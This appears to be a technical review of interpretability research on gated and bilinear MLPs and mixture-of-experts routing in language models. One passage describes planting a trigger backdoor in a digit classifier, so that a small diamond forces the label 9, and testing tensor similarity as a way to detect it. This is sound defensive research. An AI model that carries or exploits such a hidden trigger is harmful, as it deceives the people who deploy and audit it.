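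Kong and colleagues tested the Swish dip by clamping negative gate readings to zero. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they clamped the 1% of neurons whose gate readings deviated most from a bell curve. To raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to clamp about 35% of each layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. Only the clamp on the 1% greatly reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On eight tests of other abilities in Llama, it raised the error rate by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 for the clamp on the neurons closest to a bell curve. Small negative gate readings therefore matter in some neurons. But Kong and colleagues did not sort the neurons by the relation between their three vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the six classes depends on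 the dip.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured whether neurons write with or against what they read while models process text. They trained ungated models of up to 405 million parameters and found that 83% of the neurons in the largest wrote against their reading direction. Reversing the output vectors of such neurons shifted the model's output towards common tokens. In their ungated models with four to twelve layers, neurons that strengthen their input first appeared around the middle layers and became more common in later ones, the opposite of the order in gated models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* had also found most depletion-like neurons in GPT-2's earlier layers. Oh and colleagues' models use rotary positions and modern web data, so the contrast with gated models probably doesn't come from GPT-2's older design and training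 data.

In ungated models, the sign from the weights agreed with the sign on real text for 96–99% of neurons. In gated models, the two can differ. Oh and colleagues use the average gradient of the activation as a neuron's reading direction:

$$\nabla_x a = \text{Swish}'(g)\, u\, w_{\text{gate}} + \text{Swish}(g)\, w_{\text{in}}$$

For the "review" neuron, $w_{\text{gate}}$ is perpendicular to $w_{\text{out}}$, so only the second term counts. If the gate reading is 3 on 5% of tokens and −1 on the rest, the average of $\text{Swish}(g)$ is −0.11. By this average, the neuron counts as writing against its input, even though it strengthens that input whenever its gate is open. Either label can be right, depending on whether the question is about the typical small effect, which the average describes, or the rare large one, which the weights describe.

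This may explain part of a disagreement between two studies of OLMo-1B. Gerstner and Schütze found enrichment-like cosines in early layers and depletion-like ones in late layers. Oh and colleagues looked at the 16 strongest neurons in each layer and found that they write against their input through most of the model, then strengthen it in the last layer. In the first layers, they found strengthening when they used the weights alone but weakening when they measured on text. The studies also count different neurons, since Gerstner and Schütze take the median of a whole layer and Oh and colleagues take its extremes.

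*Weakening neurons* (2026), a follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues, sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening kinds, and its title attributes an "outsize influence" to the weakening ones. An ablation to test what a class does would have to treat the sign cases separately. Completely removing a conditional enrichment neuron also removes the cases where its gate is negative and it weakens its input, so the effects of removing the strengthening and the weakening could partly cancel in the measured loss.

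## Can a gated MLP be understood from its weights alone?

The Swish function causes much of the difficulty in reading a SwiGLU neuron from its weights. Without it, the layer is a bilinear MLP, and linear algebra can describe what the layer computes for every possible input without running any text through the model.

Put the neurons' input vectors in the rows of a matrix $W$, their gate vectors in the rows of $V$, and their output vectors in the columns of $P$. A bilinear MLP then computes

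$$m(x) = P\,\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two papers worked out how to read such a layer. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, introduced the method with small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended it to language models with up to 16 layers.

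### The output as a quadratic form

Choose a direction $u$ in the residual stream, such as the unembedding vector of one token, and ask how far the layer pushes the stream along it. Each neuron contributes the product of its two readings, weighted by how well its output vector matches $u$. The sum is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two coordinates of $x$:

$$u \cdot m(x) = x^T Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_n (u \cdot w_{\text{out}}^n)\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(w_{\text{in}}^n (w_{\text{gate}}^n)^T + w_{\text{gate}}^n (w_{\text{in}}^n)^T\Big)$$

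The averaging inside the brackets makes $Q$ symmetric. It doesn't change the output, because $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, so only the sum $Q_{ij} + Q_{ji}$ matters. The symmetric version also removes ambiguities in the neurons, since $Q$ stays the same if we flip the signs of a neuron's input and output vectors or swap its gate and input vectors.

Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. Its entry $b_{aij}$ is the coefficient of the product of input coordinates $i$ and $j$ in output coordinate $a$. For a stream of width 512 the tensor has 134 million entries, but analyzing one output direction requires only the 512 by 512 matrix $Q$.

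A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, so

$$u \cdot m(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Here the eigenvectors act as features. Each is an input direction, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of its effect on $u$. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so one can study them separately and drop those with small eigenvalues.

The smallest example is a single neuron that multiplies two coordinates. With $w_{\text{in}} = (1,0)$, $w_{\text{gate}} = (0,1)$ and an output vector equal to $u$, the output along $u$ is $x_1x_2$, and

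$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If only one input is present, as in $x = (1,0)$, the two squared terms cancel. If both are present, $x = (1,1)$, the first term gives 1 and the second gives 0. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicates an AND. Because the terms are squared, though, an eigenvector responds equally to a direction and its opposite, so $x = (-1,-1)$ also gives 1.

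Appending a constant 1 to $x$ lets biases fit into the same form. Layer normalisation multiplies the layer's input by the scalar $1/\sigma(x)$, so it multiplies the quadratic form by the square of that scalar.

### An MLP inside path expansion

The 2021 framework stopped at the MLP because a nonlinear function doesn't split over a sum. A quadratic form does split, into pairs. Take a one-layer sequential model in which one head attends from the current token $B$ to an earlier token $A$ with weight $\alpha$. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the tokens' embeddings. The MLP reads $e_B + \alpha W_{OV}\, e_A$, and its output along $u$ contains the term

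$$2\alpha\; e_B^T\, Q\, W_{OV}\, e_A$$

This term depends jointly on the source token, the current token and, through $u$, the predicted next token. A bilinear MLP can therefore correct the "keep … in bay" error of attention-only models by lowering the logit of "bay" only when the source token is "keep" and the current token is "in". The entry that does this is visible in the weights.

Pearce and colleagues read off such terms in their one-layer model, which has 22 million parameters, no normalisation layers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories where quotation marks only open or close speech. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights towards a quotation mark were for a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

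They also subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs from the direction for "swim". One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue was less specific, responding both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes. The clothing response fits "swim" as the first part of "swimsuit".

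### Digits, where the eigenvectors are pictures

An eigenvector in an image classifier can be viewed as an image, because the embedding matrix maps it back to pixels. Pearce and colleagues trained models with one bilinear layer on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing pictures. For each class, they used its output direction as $u$. The top eigenvectors for digits looked like whole digits or characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detected its horizontal top stroke at different heights. For clothing, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

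The model needs only a few eigenvectors to classify digits accurately. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Models of the same size trained from different random starting points also had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

The method also passed a test with a known answer. In a 2023 interpretability challenge, a network had learned to label an MNIST image "true" if it resembled either a secret target image or that target's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. The eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue was the secret target. A single eigenvector is enough because its dot product with the input is squared, which gives the same result for the target and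 its negative. However, the method can't be applied to the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear, and the task suits a quadratic layer unusually well.

Intervention gives stronger evidence. Pearce and colleagues used only the weights to compute a faint pattern from the eigenvectors for one digit, then added it to every image. The pattern made the model misclassify other digits as that one, and lowered accuracy much more than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. In a model trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors put weight on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. A pattern confined to those pixels also caused misclassifications, so inspecting the weights had exposed a flaw that test accuracy would not show.

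### What the weights revealed in language models

Deeper layers have no ready-made list of output directions. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained on a model's activations to split them into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, they examined in detail an output feature that is active after words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe".

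The interaction matrix for this feature resembles an AND. Input features that raise negative words interact strongly with input features for negation, while neither group interacts much with itself. So if the story so far suggests "bad" and the current token is "not", the layer favours "good". The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be for $x_1x_2$. Using only the two corresponding eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their check is also weaker than the interventions on the digit models, because it only measures correlation with an activation.

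A broader test covered many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On tokens where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before:

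| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The first and last autoencoders reconstruct the activations almost equally well, yet an analyst who used the first would conclude that the layer has no simple structure. The correlation was still rising at the end. The result supports the claim that simple structure exists, but shows that finding it depends on directions learned from data.

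### What it costs to drop the nonlinearity

An interpretable layer has little practical value if it makes models much worse. Shazeer found in 2020 that bilinear layers beat ordinary ReLU layers in language models and came close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer models with about 30 million parameters:

| MLP | Loss after equal data | Loss after equal training time |
|---|---|---|
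| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU (gated, with ReLU) | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model, but the bilinear layer is faster to compute, so the two performed equally well given the same training time. Pearce and colleagues note that this speed advantage may disappear with better-optimised SwiGLU code.

*Tensor-Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) compares bilinear and SwiGLU layers in larger models, with about 500 million parameters, trained on web text to a loss of 3.0. Both kinds of layer needed about the same number of training steps. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with the entrywise product of two linear attention patterns, so the attention layers also contained only sums and products. With both changes, the model needed about 4% more data. At the size of GPT-2 small, the fully bilinear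 versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings that others had tuned for softmax attention at that size. No one seems to have tested bilinear layers at the scale of today's leading models.

### Several layers at once

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so each added layer doubles the polynomial degree, and a stack of $L$ layers computes a polynomial of degree $2^L$. In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the second layer for each digit, then used each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the first layer. This produces a tree whose number of branches grows as $d_{\text{model}}^L$. For a 12-layer model as wide as GPT-2 small, the tree would have about $10^{34}$ branches. Pearce and colleagues regard the full tree as a tool for toy models.

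Some questions about a stack have cheaper answers, including whether two stacks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compute a cosine similarity between the weight tensors of two whole models without ever writing the tensors out. For a pair of neurons, one in each model, with reading vectors $l, r$ and $l', r'$, the inner product of the symmetrised products is

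$$\tfrac12\big[(l\cdot l')(r\cdot r') + (l\cdot r')(r\cdot l')\big]$$

The next layer's comparison uses only a table of these numbers, for all pairs of neurons, from the layer below. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of layers, not with the size of the full tensor. The similarity equals 1 exactly when the two models compute the same function up to a positive scale factor, even if they distribute it differently among their neurons.

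They tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off. They continued training a bilinear classifier of house-number digits on data where images with a small black diamond had the label 9. The model learned this in 96% of cases, while its test accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. They then scored how sharply each measure separates the versions of the model before and after the backdoor:

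| Measure of similarity | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images and shows which output changed. But it requires an earlier, clean version of the model for comparison, which an auditor who receives only the finished model doesn't have. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied it to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, where it showed distinct stages of training that other measures blurred. They say their experiments show more thoroughly that a function has changed than which components changed it.

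### How far is SwiGLU from bilinear?

The models people use have SwiGLU or GeGLU layers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no tensor of this kind exists for a layer with a nonlinear gate. One can still stack the three weight matrices into an array, but that array doesn't act on the input as a single operation.

The Swish function does, however, contain a linear part that one can separate exactly:

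$$\text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} = \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g}{2}\tanh\frac{g}{2}$$

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the gate reading and $u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is the input reading. (From here on, $u$ means this reading, not an output direction.) Since $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = \tfrac12 g + \tfrac12 g\tanh(g/2)$, a SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer with the same weights and its output halved, plus a remainder of $\tfrac12\, g\,u\tanh(g/2)$ for each neuron.

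The remainder is small when the gate reading is near zero. At $g = 0.2$, Swish gives 0.11, against 0.10 for the linear part. Far from zero the remainder is large, and Swish acts as an on-off switch, giving 3.93 at $g = 4$ and −0.07 at $g = -4$. The neuron then computes either nearly the full product $gu$ or almost nothing. If most gate readings are far from zero, one can record which gates are open for a given input and approximate the layer by a quadratic form, with $Q$ summed only over the open neurons. For a ReLU gate the same sum would be exact. Recording the open gates resembles freezing the attention patterns in the 2021 framework, and it has the same drawback, since the set of open gates depends on the input. *TensorLens* (2026) goes further and writes an entire transformer as one linear operator, but the operator has to be computed anew for each text.

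Understanding a gated MLP from its weights alone requires approximation. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the quadratic function that best fits a layer, gated or not, if its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The fit needs no training and no data beyond the mean and spread of the inputs.

For a SwiGLU neuron whose gate and input readings are independent bell curves centred on zero, the best quadratic fit turns out to be simple. It is the half-strength product $gu/2$ plus a constant times $u$. The constant is the average of $\tfrac{g}{2}\tanh\tfrac{g}{2}$, so the fit adds a linear map to the bilinear layer. Working out the averages gives the share of the neuron's variance that each version misses:

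| Standard deviation of the gate reading | Missed by the half-strength product alone | Missed after adding the linear term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% |
| 4 | 49% | 21% |

Under favourable assumptions, a quadratic approximation captures roughly four fifths or more of a typical neuron's variance. Assuming independence is reasonable for many neurons, since most gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular. Assuming that gates are centred on zero is much less safe. Suppose a neuron's gate reading averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, so its gate is nearly always closed. The best linear fit to Swish is then almost flat, at about −0.2. On the one token in about 740 where the gate reading exceeds 1, Swish is at least 0.73, while the fit gives about −0.23, which has the wrong sign. The fit still accounts for 79% of this neuron's variance, because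 it is accurate on the common tokens, where the neuron's effect is small. An approximation can therefore explain most of a neuron's variance and still miss its main function.

Kong and colleagues' clamping experiment suggests that errors in a Gaussian fit matter in practice. The neurons that mattered most for grammar had the least bell-shaped gate readings, which a Gaussian fits least reliably.

Belrose and Rigg tested their formulas on an ungated ReLU classifier of MNIST digits, where the quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. The fits also predicted how the original network fails. When they removed the linear fit's four most important directions from every image, the network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten directions brought it close to chance, though people could still read the digits.

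Their method has practical limits. Even for MNIST images, an exact quadratic fit to realistic inputs would have required a matrix with about 95 billion entries. They started instead from the fit for uncorrelated inputs, which takes little compute, and improved it by training on samples. Fits of higher degree are infeasible for wide layers. They expect the approach to be useful for transformers but didn't try it on one.

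Another way to read a deployed model's weights is to decompose each matrix separately. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) splits the attention and MLP matrices of Gemma-2-2B into pieces that each read one direction and write another. All 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed the paper's tests, so the results are little help in identifying which pieces matter. Decomposing the gate and input matrices separately also leaves out the multiplication between them, which is the main thing a gated layer adds.

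### Converting a trained model

Instead of approximating a SwiGLU model, one can turn it into a bilinear one. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues had already converted a trained model, TinyLlama-1.1B. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter $\beta$:

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-\beta g}} = \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g}{2}\tanh\frac{\beta g}{2}$$

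At $\beta = 1$ this is the function SwiGLU uses, and at $\beta = 0$ the remainder is zero. Setting $\beta$ to zero at once and lowering it gradually both led to the same loss after continued training on web text.

| Model | Further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

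The bilinear model should be compared with the original model after further training, because TinyLlama was first trained on a different mix of text. The original had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million, when its perplexity was about 6% higher than the original's. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues found a loss gap of about 0.05 after 400 million tokens. TinyLlama's original training used 3 trillion tokens, so the conversion takes relatively little training.

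A small loss gap doesn't mean the converted model works the same way as the original. Conversion removes half or more of what many neurons compute, and the training that follows can change which components compute what. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may alter knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and recommend using the bilinear model in its own right, not as a guide to the original. That advice is sound for someone who can choose which model to deploy, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing model unless experiments show that particular circuits survive conversion. Mapping the same circuit in TinyLlama before and after conversion would test this directly, but neither paper reports doing so.

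### Which output direction?

The eigenvectors depend on the chosen output direction. Another direction gives a different $Q$ and a new set of eigenvectors, which may share no features with the first. A digit classifier has ten obvious directions, one per digit. In the middle of a language model, the obvious source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, which is trained on the model's activations and so brings back the dependence on data that weight analysis was meant to avoid.

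Pearce and colleagues describe a decomposition that doesn't require choosing an output direction first. It flattens the tensor into a matrix, with outputs on one side and pairs of inputs on the other, and finds the output directions with the largest total effect. On MNIST, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. They judged these directions meaningful but no easier to interpret than the ten digits, and they did not report the same analysis for a language model.

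The eigenvectors of one symmetric matrix are also perpendicular, while a model's features need not be. Suppose a layer responds to two unit-length features $a$ and $b$ with a cosine of 0.6, so that $Q = aa^T + bb^T$. The eigenvectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the layer's output exactly, but neither eigenvector is one of the features. Pearce and colleagues suggest sparse decompositions of the tensor, whose directions need not be perpendicular. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses related quadratic features to describe the activations of language models, but the weights it analyzes are the autoencoder's, not those of the model under study.

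*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) objects more broadly that bilinear analysis, like earlier circuit work, starts from a known behaviour and looks for the weights responsible, so it never gives a full account of what a model contains. This objection is fair for the negation circuit, whose analysis began with a particular feature. It applies less to tensor similarity, which covers the whole function at once, though a single similarity score doesn't explain how the model works.

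Scale remains the weakest point. The largest bilinear language model in these eigenvector studies has 335 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 medium, and its analysis covered correlations for individual features, not a circuit across layers. Riggs has released the 500-million-parameter models, which include a SwiGLU model and a bilinear one with the same kind of attention. An experimenter could use patching to find the same induction or name-copying circuit in both, then check whether the bilinear model's weights alone would have predicted the MLP's role in it.

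## What is the unit of a circuit in a mixture-of-experts model?

A gated MLP applies all its neurons to every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains many gated MLPs, called experts, and a small matrix, the router, selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with a disclosed architecture on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all MoE models.

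| Model | Experts in a layer | Experts chosen per token | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 that always run | 6 | 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

In an MoE model, the components available to a circuit differ from token to token, so an analyst has to decide what to count as a component.

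### The router as a small unembedding

Let $r_e$ be the router's row for expert $e$, and $x$ the token's stream vector after normalisation. Each expert gets a score, and the layer adds up the outputs of the top $k$:

$$s_e = r_e \cdot x, \qquad m(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} \pi_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts with the highest scores, $E_e$ is the gated MLP of expert $e$, and $\pi_e$ is its weight. The weights usually come from a softmax over all the scores or only the $k$ highest.

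The score is linear in $x$, so it splits into contributions from upstream components in the same way as a logit. With the normalisation scalar $1/\sigma$ frozen,

$$s_e = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c r_e \cdot c$$

where $c$ runs over the outputs of the embedding, the attention heads and the earlier experts. An analyst can therefore find which head raised the score of expert 17 with the method that finds which head raised the logit of "Mary". As with logits, only differences matter for the choice, because adding the same number to every score leaves the top $k$ unchanged.

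Training often makes part of the router's input irrelevant in this way. It usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalises the model when some experts receive far more tokens than others. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that a simplified version of this loss pushes the router to give every expert the same score from any direction that all tokens share. They found signs of this in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without such a loss. It is therefore safer to subtract the average row from all the router's rows before analysing how a component affects routing.

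A router with 32 experts can read at most 32 directions of the residual stream. Ye and colleagues therefore split each stream vector into a part that the router reads and a perpendicular part that it can't. The perpendicular part can rescale all the router's scores through the normalisation, but it can't change their order. In six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, a probe on the readable part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as it must by construction. It predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time, while a probe on the unreadable part was right 65–75% of the time. Routers in adjacent layers evidently read different directions, so explaining why a token reached a certain expert in layer 9 requires tracing signals that the router in layer 8 mostly didn't read.

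### Path expansion with the routing fixed

Suppose one runs the model, records the chosen experts and their weights, and freezes both. Writing $a^{e,n}$ for the activation of neuron $n$ in expert $e$, the layer becomes

$$m(x) = \sum_{e\in S}\sum_n \pi_e\, a^{e,n}(x)\; w_{\text{out}}^{e,n}$$

With the chosen experts $S$ and their router weights $\pi_e$ held fixed, the layer is an ordinary gated MLP made of those experts' neurons, with each output vector multiplied by a constant. Whatever holds for gated neurons in dense models therefore holds here too. The attention layers are the same as in a dense model, so a search for induction heads works in OLMoE as it does in Llama. If the experts were bilinear, the layer's quadratic form for an output direction would be $\sum_{e\in S}\pi_e Q_e$, a weighted sum of forms that need computing only once per expert.

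In a dense model such as GPT-2, the connection from a neuron in layer 3 to one in layer 7 exists for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE, the corresponding product of weights has an effect only when the token passes through both neurons' experts. An OLMoE expert handles one token in eight on average, so two experts in different layers would both handle about one in 64 if the routing choices were independent. Large virtual weights between two experts therefore mean little unless we know how often tokens pass through both.

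Context also changes which experts process a word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. The experts for the two uses overlapped by only 14% at each of the first two steps measured. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a weaker effect in gpt-oss-20b, where "apple" in everyday text and in text about code shared most experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. Two patching prompts that differ by one word may therefore activate different experts.

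### When removing a head changes the experts

Consider a layer that runs two of its four experts and computes the weights with a softmax over the two. The task is IOI, where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". An attention head $h$ contributes a little to each expert's score:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from everything except $h$ | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
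| Score from $h$ | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total score | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the expert's output on the logit difference | +1 | +4 | −2 | 0 |

Experts A and B run, with weights 0.71 and 0.29, and together they add 1.87 to the logit difference. Suppose $h$ also adds 0.5 directly, and its signal is too small to change what any expert computes. Removing $h$ lowers B's score to 1.8 and raises C's to 2.1, so C replaces B and the layer adds only 0.07.

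| What the experimenter lets change when removing $h$ | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Only the head's direct contribution | 0.50 |
| Also the weights of A and B | 0.62 |
| Also the choice of experts | 2.30 |

Most of the measured effect comes from replacing expert B with expert C. An analysis that freezes routing misses this effect. So does any gradient-based method, because a very small change leaves the choice of experts the same, while a larger one can switch it abruptly. Attention also uses a softmax, but a small change in its scores always produces a small change in the attention pattern.

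The outcome depends on how close the scores were. If C's score had been 1.5 instead of 2.0, B would have stayed and the loss would have been 0.62. If one in ten prompts were a near-tie like this one, the average loss would be 0.79, which describes neither kind of prompt, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use a quantity that shows in advance which group a prompt belongs to. The routing margin of expert $e$ is its score minus the threshold $\tau_e$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. If expert $f$ sets that threshold, a component $c$ contributes

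$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(r_e - r_f)\cdot c$$

to the margin. In the example, B's margin is 0.1 and the head contributes $0.3 - (-0.1) = 0.4$ to it, so removing the head must push B out. Lasy and colleagues note that the formula can fail when the removal changes which expert sets the threshold. If the head had been holding D's score down from 2.3 to 1.9, for example, D would have entered instead of C, and B's margin would have dropped to −0.5 instead of the predicted −0.3.

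A flip isn't necessarily an artefact, because the head's function may be to select expert B, much as a previous-token head matters by changing where an induction head attends. Path patching can separate the head's effect on routing from its effect on what the experts compute, by changing the head's signal first only in the router's input and then only in the experts' input.

### Removing or patching an expert

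In the same example, removing expert B could mean three things. If the experimenter subtracts B's output and leaves everything else alone, the logit difference falls by 1.16. If they give B's weight to A, it falls by 0.87. If they hide B from the router so that C takes its place, it falls by 1.67. The third method corresponds to a model that never had access to B, and the first is closest to ablating a head in GPT-2.

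Patching an expert's output from a corrupted run into a clean one requires the expert to have run on the corrupted prompt, and often it didn't. Calculating what it would have produced takes little compute, but the patch then contains a value that the model would not have used. Treating the missing output as zero matches the corrupted run more closely, but it mixes the effect of a different input with the effect of different routing.

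### Is an expert one thing?

There are several candidates for the unit of a circuit:

| Unit | Number in one OLMoE layer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 64 | may do several unrelated jobs |
| Set of experts that run together | 4.4 billion possible | most sets are rare |
| Path of experts through several layers | not a property of one layer | nearly every token may have its own |
| Neuron inside an expert | the neurons of 64 MLPs | exists only for the tokens its expert receives |
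| Feature (a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder) | 32,768 in Lasy and colleagues' study | depends on the quality of the autoencoder |

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the unit should be the whole expert. They first tested how well a few neurons could identify a concept, training classifiers on 12 models for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or kinds of LaTeX and code. In MoE models a single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly, while dense models needed many neurons. The MoE advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so having more active parameters can't explain the result.

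The comparison favours MoE models in two ways, though. First, Herbst and colleagues kept the best component in the whole model for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from (64 in each of 16 layers), whereas a dense model has one MLP per layer. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge. They describe balancing positive and negative examples before routing, not after it, so an expert could still receive mostly positive examples, and a classifier could then score well by always answering yes.

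Next they labelled experts automatically, in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they ranked texts by their largest value of $\pi_e\lVert E_e(x)\rVert$, which measures how strongly the expert writes to the residual stream. A language model read the top 20 texts and the tokens the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to distinguish 10 texts on which the expert was active from 10 on which it wasn't. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

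The descriptions of individual experts are often narrow. One OLMoE expert in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets, another in layer 14 completes the rules of role-playing games, and a Qwen3 expert in layer 44 handles the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains or single tokens.

To test whether the labels describe what experts do, they wrote new sentences from the labels alone. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the labelled expert should act at "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each, ranking the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word's logit. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. Only eight experts run for each token in OLMoE, so a place in the top eight shows little more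 than that the router chose the expert, and the first-place results are the informative ones. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive in 80% of cases. This is about the rate expected by chance, since an expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens on average. The test also measures contributions to logits without removing any experts, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an ablation.

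### Experts with several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *RouterInterp*. A model processes far more kinds of text than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. These could be related, such as anatomy and diseases, but they argue that unrelated kinds are more likely, because kinds of text that rarely occur together interfere little when they share an expert's neurons. The load-balancing loss also pushes tokens from a small batch with few topics towards all the experts.

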